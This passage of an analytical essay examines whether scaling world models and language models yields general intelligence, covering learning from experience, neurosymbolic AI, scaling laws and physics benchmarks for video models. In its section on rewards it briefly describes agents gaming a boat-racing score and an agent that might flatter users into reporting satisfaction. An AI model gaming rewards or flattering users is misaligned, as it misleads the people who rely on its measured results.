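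AI companies are also collecting records of at least one kind of real work, AI research. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. Each session can leave a record of what the agent tried and what the researcher did with the result. Such records give AI research the kind of practice data that Reed says most fields lack.

Physical skills are also easier to practise than most of the skills in Reed's examples. How a glass falls doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a simulator can in principle get it right, and a camera can check whether a robot has put the cup on the plate. If Fable 5.2 really can control robots on tasks it never trained for, some of that skill transfers without practice. Reed's objection is therefore stronger against an AI meant to master politics or business from inside a data centre than against one meant to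 help build a physical world model. Even so, faster computers don't speed up practice with real objects, so a laboratory that needs a million hours of robot experience has to buy more robots or wait.

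## The case that neither kind of scaling is enough

Reed's complaint that AI companies lack the data for practice resembles a view that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have long defended. They think intelligence comes from acting and collecting rewards, and that predicting recorded text or video cannot replace this. Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao think neural networks need explicit rules or concepts. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks it is a mistake to train on text, images and actions separately and then join them. Even Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one of the companies doing the scaling, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, Transformer reports.

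### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at many important ones. The best human data is running out, and it doesn't contain theorems or inventions that nobody has thought of yet. To go further, a system needs data that improves as the system does. An agent that acts, observes the results and keeps learning can produce such data, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would.

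They illustrate this with the history of physics. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Neither could have got beyond those explanations without testing them against the world. This argument is stronger against training on text than against training on video, since footage of a falling glass is accurate whatever the people in the room believed about gravity. But footage shows only what somebody happened to do. A model trained on it can predict what a different action would have caused but can't test the prediction.

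The agent Silver and Sutton propose would use a world model to predict the effects of its actions, including the rewards, and would correct the model throughout its life. They reject models that people build and then freeze. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls synthetic training data "a big mistake" because of what he calls the big world hypothesis: the world contains many other minds and is far more complex than any single agent, so every model of it is a rough approximation that needs constant updating. One of the hosts objected that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed, Sutton's former student, replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and repairing it. He thinks agents should learn from simulators, but only from ones they make and repair themselves. Genie doesn't meet this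 condition, because an agent practising in its worlds can't make or repair them.

Sutton goes too far when he says that nobody has built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero, one of David Silver's main projects (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*), did this for board games and Atari games, and V-JEPA 2-AC did it with a robot arm. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself. That is easier to defend, though LeCun's supporters could answer that a learned latent representation is such an abstraction.

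The main technical obstacle to lifelong learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys older knowledge. In the simplest form of training, each weight has a gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weight the opposite way, by the gradient times a step size that is the same for every weight. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate step size αᵢ for each weight wᵢ:

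wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here L is the loss. Most of the step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change. Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company in Toronto, to develop these ideas. They hope to have a much better method within a couple of years, but they would have to train a new model from scratch to use it.

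### AlphaZero, Ineffable Intelligence and the problem of rewards

Silver's own precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without imitating human games. It beat Stockfish, the chess engine grandmasters train against, and found strategies that changed how people play. Silver and Sutton stress that it kept improving with larger networks, more games and longer thinking time.

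In January 2026 Silver left DeepMind to apply this approach to everything else. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round. Writing as investors in the company, Huang and Lin describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pre-training. Silver still intends to use a lot of computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google will supply Ineffable with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

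This plan to start from nothing is stricter than the essay's position. AlphaProof, one of the essay's main examples, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. Javed says any amount of pre-training is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Someone can therefore accept the case for learning from experience and still doubt that starting from nothing is wise.

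AlphaZero also had two advantages that are rare outside games. It was given the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any move without error, and the winner was never in dispute. Silver and Sutton admit that agents of this kind never moved beyond simulators to open-ended problems. Practice in the real world is also slow. If each of AlphaProof's 100 million proofs had been a one-hour experiment, a single robot working day and night would have needed about 11,400 years, and 10,000 robots more than a year.

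Outside games, someone also has to decide what to reward. Silver and Sutton want rewards to measure consequences, such as whether people enjoyed a cake, rather than an expert's opinion of the recipe. But an agent can exploit a measured signal. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

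Silver and Sutton suggest training a network to combine several signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, and it would adjust how it combines them if the user was unhappy with the results. This could work for a fitness coach, because the user would notice a problem within weeks, but it would work less well for a medical treatment whose side effects take 20 years to appear. An agent could also learn to flatter users into reporting that they are more satisfied.

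The best reply from those who scale language models is that their systems already learn from experience. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is trial and error, and pre-training on human text makes it practical because the model's first attempts succeed often enough for it to learn from them. An agent that started from scratch and was rewarded only for proving the Riemann hypothesis would never get a reward. Silver would need to train it on a long series of easier tasks first, and people would probably have to design many of them. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, adds in Transformer's article that models trained on human writing pick up roughly normal human values, which an agent trained purely on rewards might not.

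If Silver is right, pre-training on human data should help an agent less as computing power grows, and should eventually hold it back. His position would look much weaker if, on problems without fixed rules, pre-trained agents stayed ahead of agents trained from scratch at every level of computing power.

### Explicit rules and concepts

Symbolic AI, which dominated the field in the 1980s, stores knowledge as statements and rules that a person can read, such as "an unsupported object falls". Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports that one such program saved a computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year. But people had to enter every rule by hand, and the programs failed when something unforeseen happened. Neurosymbolic AI combines rules with neural networks. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Marketplace (2025) that AI needs systems in which people have programmed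 some of the rules of the world. For example, a network might locate a glass in a camera image, while a programmed rule keeps solid objects from vanishing, as they sometimes do in Genie 4.

Marcus expects networks without such rules to fail on cases unlike their training data. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, he compares language models to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 14. His favourite example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Apple researchers found in 2025 that language models solved the puzzle with a few discs but failed completely with more. In an essay that also appeared in Communications of the ACM, Marcus wrote that nobody will "solve physics" with systems that can't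 solve the puzzle with eight discs.

A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs less than 2% of the time. So even a model that has learned the rule can fail sharply on taller towers because of rare mistakes. This is still a weakness, since a program of a few lines solves any height without error, though a language model can write and run that program.

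This kind of combination is now normal, which makes Marcus's prediction hard to test. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code behind its programming assistant, Claude Code. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the program carries out the model's requests. Marcus counts such software as neurosymbolic, and in a May post he called the trend "absolute vindication" (Marcus, 2026). However, this software manages permissions, tools and memory, while the network supplies the knowledge of the subject. Such software supports the claim that networks work better with ordinary software around them, but not that people must program the rules of the world.

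In 2024 Marcus wrote that generative AI had reached a plateau, but METR's measurements since then show rapid growth. He also wrote that its unreliability could never be solved. That prediction has held up better, since even the best models fell short in Epoch AI's November test on its own office work. In an older exchange, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that they gave more correct answers but still lacked a model of the world. To defend that claim, he needs tests that a system can't pass without such a model, like the detours that the Manhattan taxi models failed to handle.

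Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, goes further and argues that a model with fixed weights can't invent anything truly new by itself, because it can only recombine what it has stored. The human mind, in his view, keeps revising a graph of concepts. He told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, which will always have some small holes however finely its makers weave it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine language models with a symbolic procedure. As an early demonstration, it says its platform designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, which is unsurprising because scientists have published on such structures for decades.

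The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test. In July, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. thezvi's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

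Levent Alpöge chose the approach to the proof and guided Claude to a suitable starting point. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says that Claude then far outpaced him. He singles out Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of transformations. Cao could call this recombination, since Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of an earlier one, but most human discoveries are recombinations in that sense.

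Lean, the language that checked the proof, belongs to the symbolic tradition. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. But Lean only accepts or rejects steps, and the ideas here came from Alpöge and the network. So the result supports Marcus's call for hybrid systems and counts against Cao's view that new ideas need a symbolic source.

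Symbolic methods can also be very cheap. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network, built for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The program solved 13.33% of the public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with a leading neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination did better than either part alone. They don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

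### The Bitter Lesson

The classic reply to people who want built-in structure is Sutton's own *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build in their own knowledge, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes theirs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision later followed the same pattern. Sutton specifically warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries. This warning applies to Marcus's programmed rules, and it is also awkward for World Labs, which wants models that output explicit 3D scenes.

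Sutton's bitter lesson generalizes from past cases, and those cases don't show that built-in structure is useless. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. AlphaZero searched through moves using rules people had given it.

Sutton told the podcast's hosts that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They are a positive example because they made it possible to use far more computing power, and a negative one because they depend on human writing, which is finite. The same reasoning would apply to a world model trained on recorded video once the useful video runs out.

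The strongest evidence against Marcus's argument would be a neural network that reliably solved the twelve-disc Tower of Hanoi, writing out all 4,095 moves without using code or other software, and was just as reliable on unfamiliar problems with strict rules.

### Joining text, images and actions

Spiegel's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, starts from the claim that a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and cook. He thinks such problems can't be turned into manipulating symbols. The Othello result doesn't impress him because Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, can be played entirely with pencil and paper.

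He suspects that language models have turned questions about meaning into questions about grammar. People reject the sentence "the fridge is in the apple" because they know how big both things are. A system that had never seen either could reject it by learning a grammar that allows "apple" before "is in the fridge" but not "fridge" before "is in the apple". With enough text, a network could learn a vast number of such rules and sound as if it understood.

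The usual remedy is to add images, video and actions. Developers often train a separate network for each modality and then map them all into one latent space. Spiegel objects that the shared latent doesn't hold the whole meaning, because each modality has its own decoder to fill in the details, and the decoders may not agree. The links between modalities are also loose. One picture can have many correct captions, and a robot can follow one instruction with many different movements. Finally, training on the products of human thought teaches a model the concepts people already have, but not how to form new ones.

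Much of Spiegel's criticism also applies to current world models, although he thinks, like LeCun, that physical problems need something like a physical world model. He says a network trained to predict the next word will learn the easiest way to get the prediction right, and the same is true of a network trained to predict the next frame. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video first and from robot actions only later. In Genie 4's checkers demonstration, two separately trained systems communicate through text. His objection to decoders doesn't apply to JEPA, which has none. But JEPA does face the shortage he describes of data about acting with a body, since V-JEPA 2 had far less robot data than ordinary video.

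Spiegel would use one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. He uses the Bitter Lesson to criticize those who scale multimodal models, because people decided in advance that these models should treat text and images as separate streams. Supporters of scaling can answer that this is an argument for changing the inputs and scaling further. If the divisions are harmful, developers can train one network on everything from the start, which mainly requires more computing power.

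They can also point to Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Spiegel had predicted that the multimodal strategy would fail in the near term at sensorimotor reasoning and motion planning. His definition of AGI would also exclude a system that surpassed every scientist but couldn't untie a knot, even though such a system could change the world as much as people expect superintelligence to.

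A robot would seriously challenge Spiegel's argument if its language, vision and movement modules had been trained separately and it could untie unfamiliar knots or repair unfamiliar cars about as reliably as a person, without practising on them first. A company's video of a robot unscrewing a bottle cap is not enough to refute the argument.

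## What scale does and does not improve in world models

According to Sutton's bitter lesson, the methods that make the best use of growing computing power tend to be the most effective. Researchers have measured world models getting better with scale at predicting recordings similar to those in the training data, and they can forecast roughly how much better. Learning the physics behind the recordings is harder, and experiments have mostly found that scale alone doesn't achieve it.

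### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to the resources that went into training it. The simplest version is

L(C) = aC^(−α)

C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The constant a depends on the task, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. For example, if α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it has for the largest training runs, that increase would take ten years.

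This law describes only the reducible part of the loss. A model can't predict which way a shard of glass will fly, so some error remains however large the model is. Researchers add a constant to the formula to account for this error. Suppose the loss is 3.0, of which 2.0 is irreducible. Ten times the compute then lowers the total to 2.89, a drop of less than 4%. Such a small change can still matter if it comes from better predictions of the few events an agent cares about, such as a glass tipping over.

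### Laws measured on games, robots and cars

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of scaling laws in world models. The training data was about 75,000 hours of human play from the team combat game *Bleeding Edge*, including the players' controller inputs. One network turned each frame into 256 tokens, and a transformer learned to predict the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. As compute grew, the loss fell along the same kind of curve as in language models.

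The law also describes how best to divide compute between model size and data. The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.1 times as large and 3.2 times as much data. This nearly even split matches the usual finding for language models. With 540 tokens per frame instead, the split shifted to a model 4.2 times as large and only 2.3 times as much data. A developer who copies the split used for language models without checking how the system compresses its images could therefore waste a lot of compute.

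The researchers tested the 256-token law by training an 894-million-parameter model with ten times more compute than they had used to derive the law. The result came close to the prediction. They found the same pattern in 14 days of recordings from a robot arm. This is good evidence that more scale makes world models predict better, at least when the test resembles the training data. Lower loss also correlated with better generated video (around 0.8).

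Pearce and colleagues did not measure whether an agent acts better when its world model has lower loss. They suggest that as loss falls, a model may first get shapes and colours right, then textures and physics, then rare interactions between objects, and finally the behaviour of other players. If so, the model gets the rare events that matter most to a robot right only after most of the other features.

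World modelling may also help a model learn more from its other training data. In the 540-token version, only 16 tokens per frame describe the player's action. A model that learns only to imitate the player gets feedback on those 16, while one that also predicts the frame gets feedback on all 556. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) studies this effect in self-driving, where earlier work had found that each tenfold increase in data brings a roughly constant gain. According to its subtitle, world models "amplify" the data scaling law. This supports the claim that world modelling helps train a driving system, which is much weaker than the claim that it leads to general intelligence.

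Performance can improve smoothly with scale but still improve slowly. V-JEPA 2 gained only one percentage point from eleven times as much video. Nobody can tell from the slope of a loss curve whether, or at what scale, a new ability will appear.

### Atlas

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces the newest large world model for which a developer has claimed a scaling trend. World Labs, which announced the model on 1 September, says its performance improves with more training compute and expects the trend to continue. The passage that makes this claim includes no curve or exponent and doesn't define performance, so readers can't tell which abilities improve or whether ten times the compute makes Atlas 1% or 30% better.

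World Labs trained Atlas from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The model attaches each input image to a position in space and generates new views consistent with all of them. Given one ground-level photo of a garden, it produced an aerial view that showed the garden accurately but made up everything around it. With a second photo, it placed a neighbouring cottage correctly, and with a third, it placed the main house correctly too. World Labs says two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction and that Atlas beats models trained only for reconstruction.

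If those results hold up, one general model has overtaken specialized ones, as believers in scaling would expect. But most of the demonstrations concern how a scene looks from a new viewpoint. A model can place every wall and doorway correctly without being able to predict how hard someone must push a glass to tip it over. Using more compute to improve the first ability may do little for the second.

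### Plenty of video, few actions

Under the 256-token law, data has to grow about as fast as the model. Ordinary video is plentiful enough for now. NVIDIA selected 200 million high-quality clips for the main stage of training Cosmos-Predict2.5, which would be about 560,000 hours if the clips averaged ten seconds each. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours. But the total amount of video matters less than how much of it shows something a model still needs to learn, and far less remains after a developer discards duplicates, cartoons and people talking to the camera.

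Recordings that include actions are much scarcer. A camera captures a hand turning a key but not the signals sent to the muscles or the force on the key. To record actions, someone has to attach an instrument to whatever is acting. Games record actions automatically, but the records belong to the companies that run them. Pearce and colleagues got their game data through a partnership with the developer, which had collected it over about two years. A robot also records its own commands, but only while somebody pays to run it. Pearce and colleagues had 14 days (336 hours) of robot data, less than 0.5% of what they had from the game.

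First-person video of everyday tasks falls in between. It shows what hands do from the viewpoint a robot would have, but people rarely film themselves doing chores. Transformer reports that start-ups now pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads while they cook and clean. This footage still doesn't record force, so a model has to infer the action from its visible effect.

Oliver Cameron's remark that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents" implies that a leap like the one to GPT-3 lies ahead. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Under the 256-token law, a world model 117 times as large would need about 17,000 times the compute and 140 times the data, or 140 million hours of video instead of one million. If loss scales with compute at an exponent of 0.05, that increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 38%.

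Cameron runs a company that recently raised $310 million to build these models, and his comparison assumes that they will follow the path of language models. They might, but GPT-3's developers could collect more text from the internet, while a developer who needs a hundred times more footage from forehead cameras has to hire a hundred times more people or train a model that learns more from each hour. Dreamer 4 got most of the benefit of 2,541 hours of recorded actions from just 100 hours, which is encouraging, though the result comes from only one game.

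### Balls that are too slow

Lower loss would be enough if a model could predict video well only by learning the laws of motion. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn these laws. They used a simple simulator to control exactly what each model had seen. Its videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. They trained models of 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each kind, then gave the models three frames of a new video and measured the error in the speed of the generated balls.

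For speeds and sizes within the training range, scale reduced the error almost to the limit of measurement. For a ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest, and the measuring method itself had an error of 0.010. But when the balls were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data and larger models did not consistently reduce this error, and a model of 456 million parameters did no better.

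The mistakes show that the models had instead learned to find the most similar examples in their training data and continue the video in the same way. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0. When they showed it a slower ball, it tended to speed the ball up. They then added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls also moved from right to left. The new model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction in mid-flight, which no law of motion allows.

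Similarity depended most on colour, followed by size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a red square turned it into a ball as soon as the input frames ended. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, but it covers many pixels, and training on pixels rewards a model for getting it right.

Scale did help with new combinations of familiar things. The researchers used another simulator with eight types of object, including jars, bars and balls, and put four types in each scene, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten for testing and asked people to judge whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

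| Test | Least data | Middle | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed balls outside the training range: speed error, 90-million-parameter model | 0.433 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| New combinations of familiar objects: share of implausible videos, 456-million-parameter model | 67% | 18% | 10% |

With the most data, the smaller of these two models still produced implausible videos 24% of the time in the second test, so model size mattered too. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add more combinations, not just more hours of the same ones. The smallest training set, which led to the 67% rate, contained only six combinations, but these included every pair of object types. Seeing each pair interact was therefore not enough for the model to predict what four objects would do together.

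This is a problem for training on real video. Eight types of object make only 70 combinations of four, so a training set with 60 of them covers nearly everything. A thousand types make about 41 billion, and no collection of clips will include most of those. A model will have to learn rules that apply to all of them, and the experiments with single balls suggest that these models don't readily do so.

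Some errors occur because video leaves out information the model needs. When a ball is almost exactly as wide as a gap, the difference may be less than a pixel, so the model can't determine from the video whether the ball will fit. A higher-resolution camera would help with the ball, but not with determining whether a sealed box is full.

### Physics-IQ and its leaders

Kang and colleagues used small models and cartoon-like scenes, whereas Physics-IQ tests full-size video generators on recordings of real experiments, such as a ball knocking over dominoes. Its 66 experiments cover solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. The researchers filmed each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model usually gets the frame at three seconds and a description of the set-up, and must generate the remaining five seconds. INSAIT's *New benchmark Physics-IQ challenges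 AI video models understanding of the physical world* summarizes the original finding that generators such as Sora and Runway made compelling videos but failed to capture the physics accurately.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found faults that affected 57.6% of the benchmark's test samples. One description had a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, although the platform was still. Another left out how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, so nobody could predict whether it would reach the duck. In other videos, irrelevant background movement counted towards the score. The researchers rewrote the descriptions to give enough information to predict the outcome without revealing it.

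The corrected score has four parts. Three measure how much the movement in the generated video overlaps with the real movement, taking into account where and when it happens and how strong it is. The fourth compares the pixels. Each part is scored relative to the second recording of the same experiment, because even two real runs never match exactly. For example, if the movement in the two real recordings overlaps by 80% and the movement in the generated video overlaps with the first by 40%, the model scores 50% on that part. The final score is the average over all parts and videos, and a second real recording would score 100%.

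These corrections moved Wan 2.2 from first place to third among six models and reversed the order of four of the 15 pairs. OpenAI's Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than it had in October 2025, so a company can change a model without changing its name. Small differences between models on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence of progress.

In July, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported scores on the corrected test of 40.4% for its model, LingBot-Video, and 39.5% for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. By 16 September, the highest score among 17 models was 45.5%, from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026). A second recording of the same event would score 100%, so the best model is still less than halfway there. The test is strict about timing, and a domino that falls correctly but half a second late loses points. Timing also matters for robots, which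 can miss an object if they reach for it too late.

The rise of five points in two months is fast, but scale doesn't explain all of it. *StrucPhysVideo* compared ordinary captions for its training videos with captions focused on physics. The physics captions gave the best results for both existing models it tested, which had 5 billion and 30 billion parameters. *Agentic Physics-Grounded Video Generation via Memory-Augmented In-Context Reasoning* (October 2026) improves results on the same benchmark by finding physical errors in a finished video and repairing only the affected parts. These changes of method suggest that video models can do better physics than they usually show, but that ordinary training doesn't bring out this ability.

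### PAN 2

Eric Xing's institute attempted to build a better simulator through the design of PAN 2, an open model it released in November. The model's architecture, generative latent prediction, includes the decoder that Xing criticizes JEPA for removing. The user supplies an opening scene and describes an action in words. WAM reports advanced results on several benchmarks covering six abilities, including physical consistency, keeping track of objects and consistency across viewpoints. It gives no scores, so these results can't yet be compared with those of the Physics-IQ leaders.

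A written description can give away the result, as with the captions in Genie 4's checkers demonstration. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the prompt said it would. A fair test of PAN 2 would describe only the push and have the model predict whether the glass tips, slides or stays put. Anyone can now run this test because the model is open. Researchers could also use its training code to train the same design at several sizes, which would show how much of its performance comes from scale.

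### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately without knowing the underlying law. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and spacecraft. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

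They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer of 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already used this law internally should have needed only a few examples to predict forces well. Instead, this model's predictions were poor even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues also ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas,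 none close to Newton's. Three didn't include distance. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found the correct law every time.

The force task was harder than it seems because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model could infer very little from the positions about one of the two masses in the formula. But this doesn't explain why the formulas changed from one sample to the next, or why they left out distance, which the model could have calculated from the positions.

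Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, which complicates the earlier evidence that a network trained on moves learns the board. They fine-tuned such networks to output the whole board. The resulting boards often contained errors, but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The networks had kept enough information to predict the next move, but sometimes no more than that. A model that learns from video could also leave out details that rarely affect its predictions. If full and empty boxes look different only when someone tries to lift them, and few clips show that, training may do little to teach the model the difference.

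### Whether larger and more varied training would help

Believers in scaling can reply that all these models were trained on very narrow data. A network trained only on coloured balls could learn any rule that fits them, not necessarily Newton's laws, whereas one trained on millions of hours of sport, traffic and cooking must learn something that works for all of them. Kang and colleagues' results partly support this. Their model correctly handled a range of speeds missing from its training data when that data included speeds both above and below the gap, as long as the gap was small. It also handled collisions correctly if the training data surrounded the missing cases. More varied data would bring many cases that are now outside the training range inside it.

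In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the orbit study and first examined how the model represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model started training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. After 20 billion tokens of training, it had learned only roughly which positions were close together, so it couldn't learn a law that depends on distance.

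Liu and colleagues measured how this map improves with scale, using a simpler motion in one dimension. In small experiments, its error followed

error ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Ten times the data cut the error by 93%, far more than in a typical scaling law for loss. Doubling the number of bins, however, required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed markedly, and widening the network hardly helped. Using only 128 bins helped dramatically. Scale was fixing a problem that the researchers could largely remove by changing the design.

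The model then received exact coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to correct for its own errors, and its predictions became better than those of the models with bins. But it still hadn't found Newton's law. Its activations encoded the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits, and the force only approximately.

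The last change was to let the model see only the two most recent positions. Newton's laws need no more than that. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + gₜΔt²

where r is now the planet's position and gₜ is the acceleration that gravity causes there. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse by continuing a curve, so the model had to work out the pull of gravity. Its activations now encoded the force almost perfectly.

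This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn Newton's law from positions alone, which supports the hope of learning physics from observation. But it is also evidence against the idea that lower prediction error leads to such laws. The Keplerian model, which saw 100 positions, predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian model, which saw two, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out small errors. A developer who chose between them by their loss would have chosen the Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation.

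Their solution also depended on knowing the answer in advance, because they limited the model to two positions knowing that Newton's laws need only two. A household robot's memory can't be limited this way, because the robot has to remember objects that have gone out of view. World models of real scenes therefore need a long memory, which is what let the orbit model predict orbits without learning the law.

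The newest evidence is therefore mixed. More varied data clearly extends the range in which a world model works, and scores on Physics-IQ are rising. But where researchers have isolated the causes of gains, much of the improvement came from better captions, error correction and design changes. De Witte concludes that current video generators capture regularities that usually agree with physics but don't enforce its laws, and leaves open whether watching video without acting can ever be enough. The taxi models provide similar evidence, since they broke down when forced off familiar routes.

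How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A warehouse robot handles similar boxes every day, and enough data could cover nearly everything it meets. A superintelligence would have to predict how machines, materials and medicines behave before anyone has made them, and no existing footage shows those. Physics-IQ can't test this ability, because nobody outside the companies knows which of its experiments resemble clips in a model's training data. A more direct test would be to train one design at several sizes on varied real video, leave out all footage of some class of events, such as collisions above a certain speed, and check whether the error on those events falls as the model grows.

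## How much world models improve spatial reasoning

Understanding the physical world includes continuing a video correctly and answering questions about a scene without acting in it, such as whether the fridge would be on the left if you came in through the other door. Vision-language models are much worse than people at answering such questions. World models might help, because many of them learn to predict the view from a new position, which these questions require. This ability also helped agents most in the *World-in-World* experiments. Researchers have tried several ways of giving it to vision-language models, and one team reports a gain of 28 percentage points on one test. But ordinary training on spatial questions, without a learned world model, has also produced large gains.

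### Three tests and the human standard

*SAT* (Ray, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about movement. For example, a model is shown a photo of a living room and has to say whether turning left by 90 degrees and walking forward would take the viewer further from the sofa. Other questions cover how the camera moved between two pictures, whether an object moved, which way to turn to face something, and what a person standing elsewhere would see. Each question has two answer choices, so guessing scores 50%. Most of the test uses simulated apartments. The part with real photos, SAT-Real, has only 150 questions.

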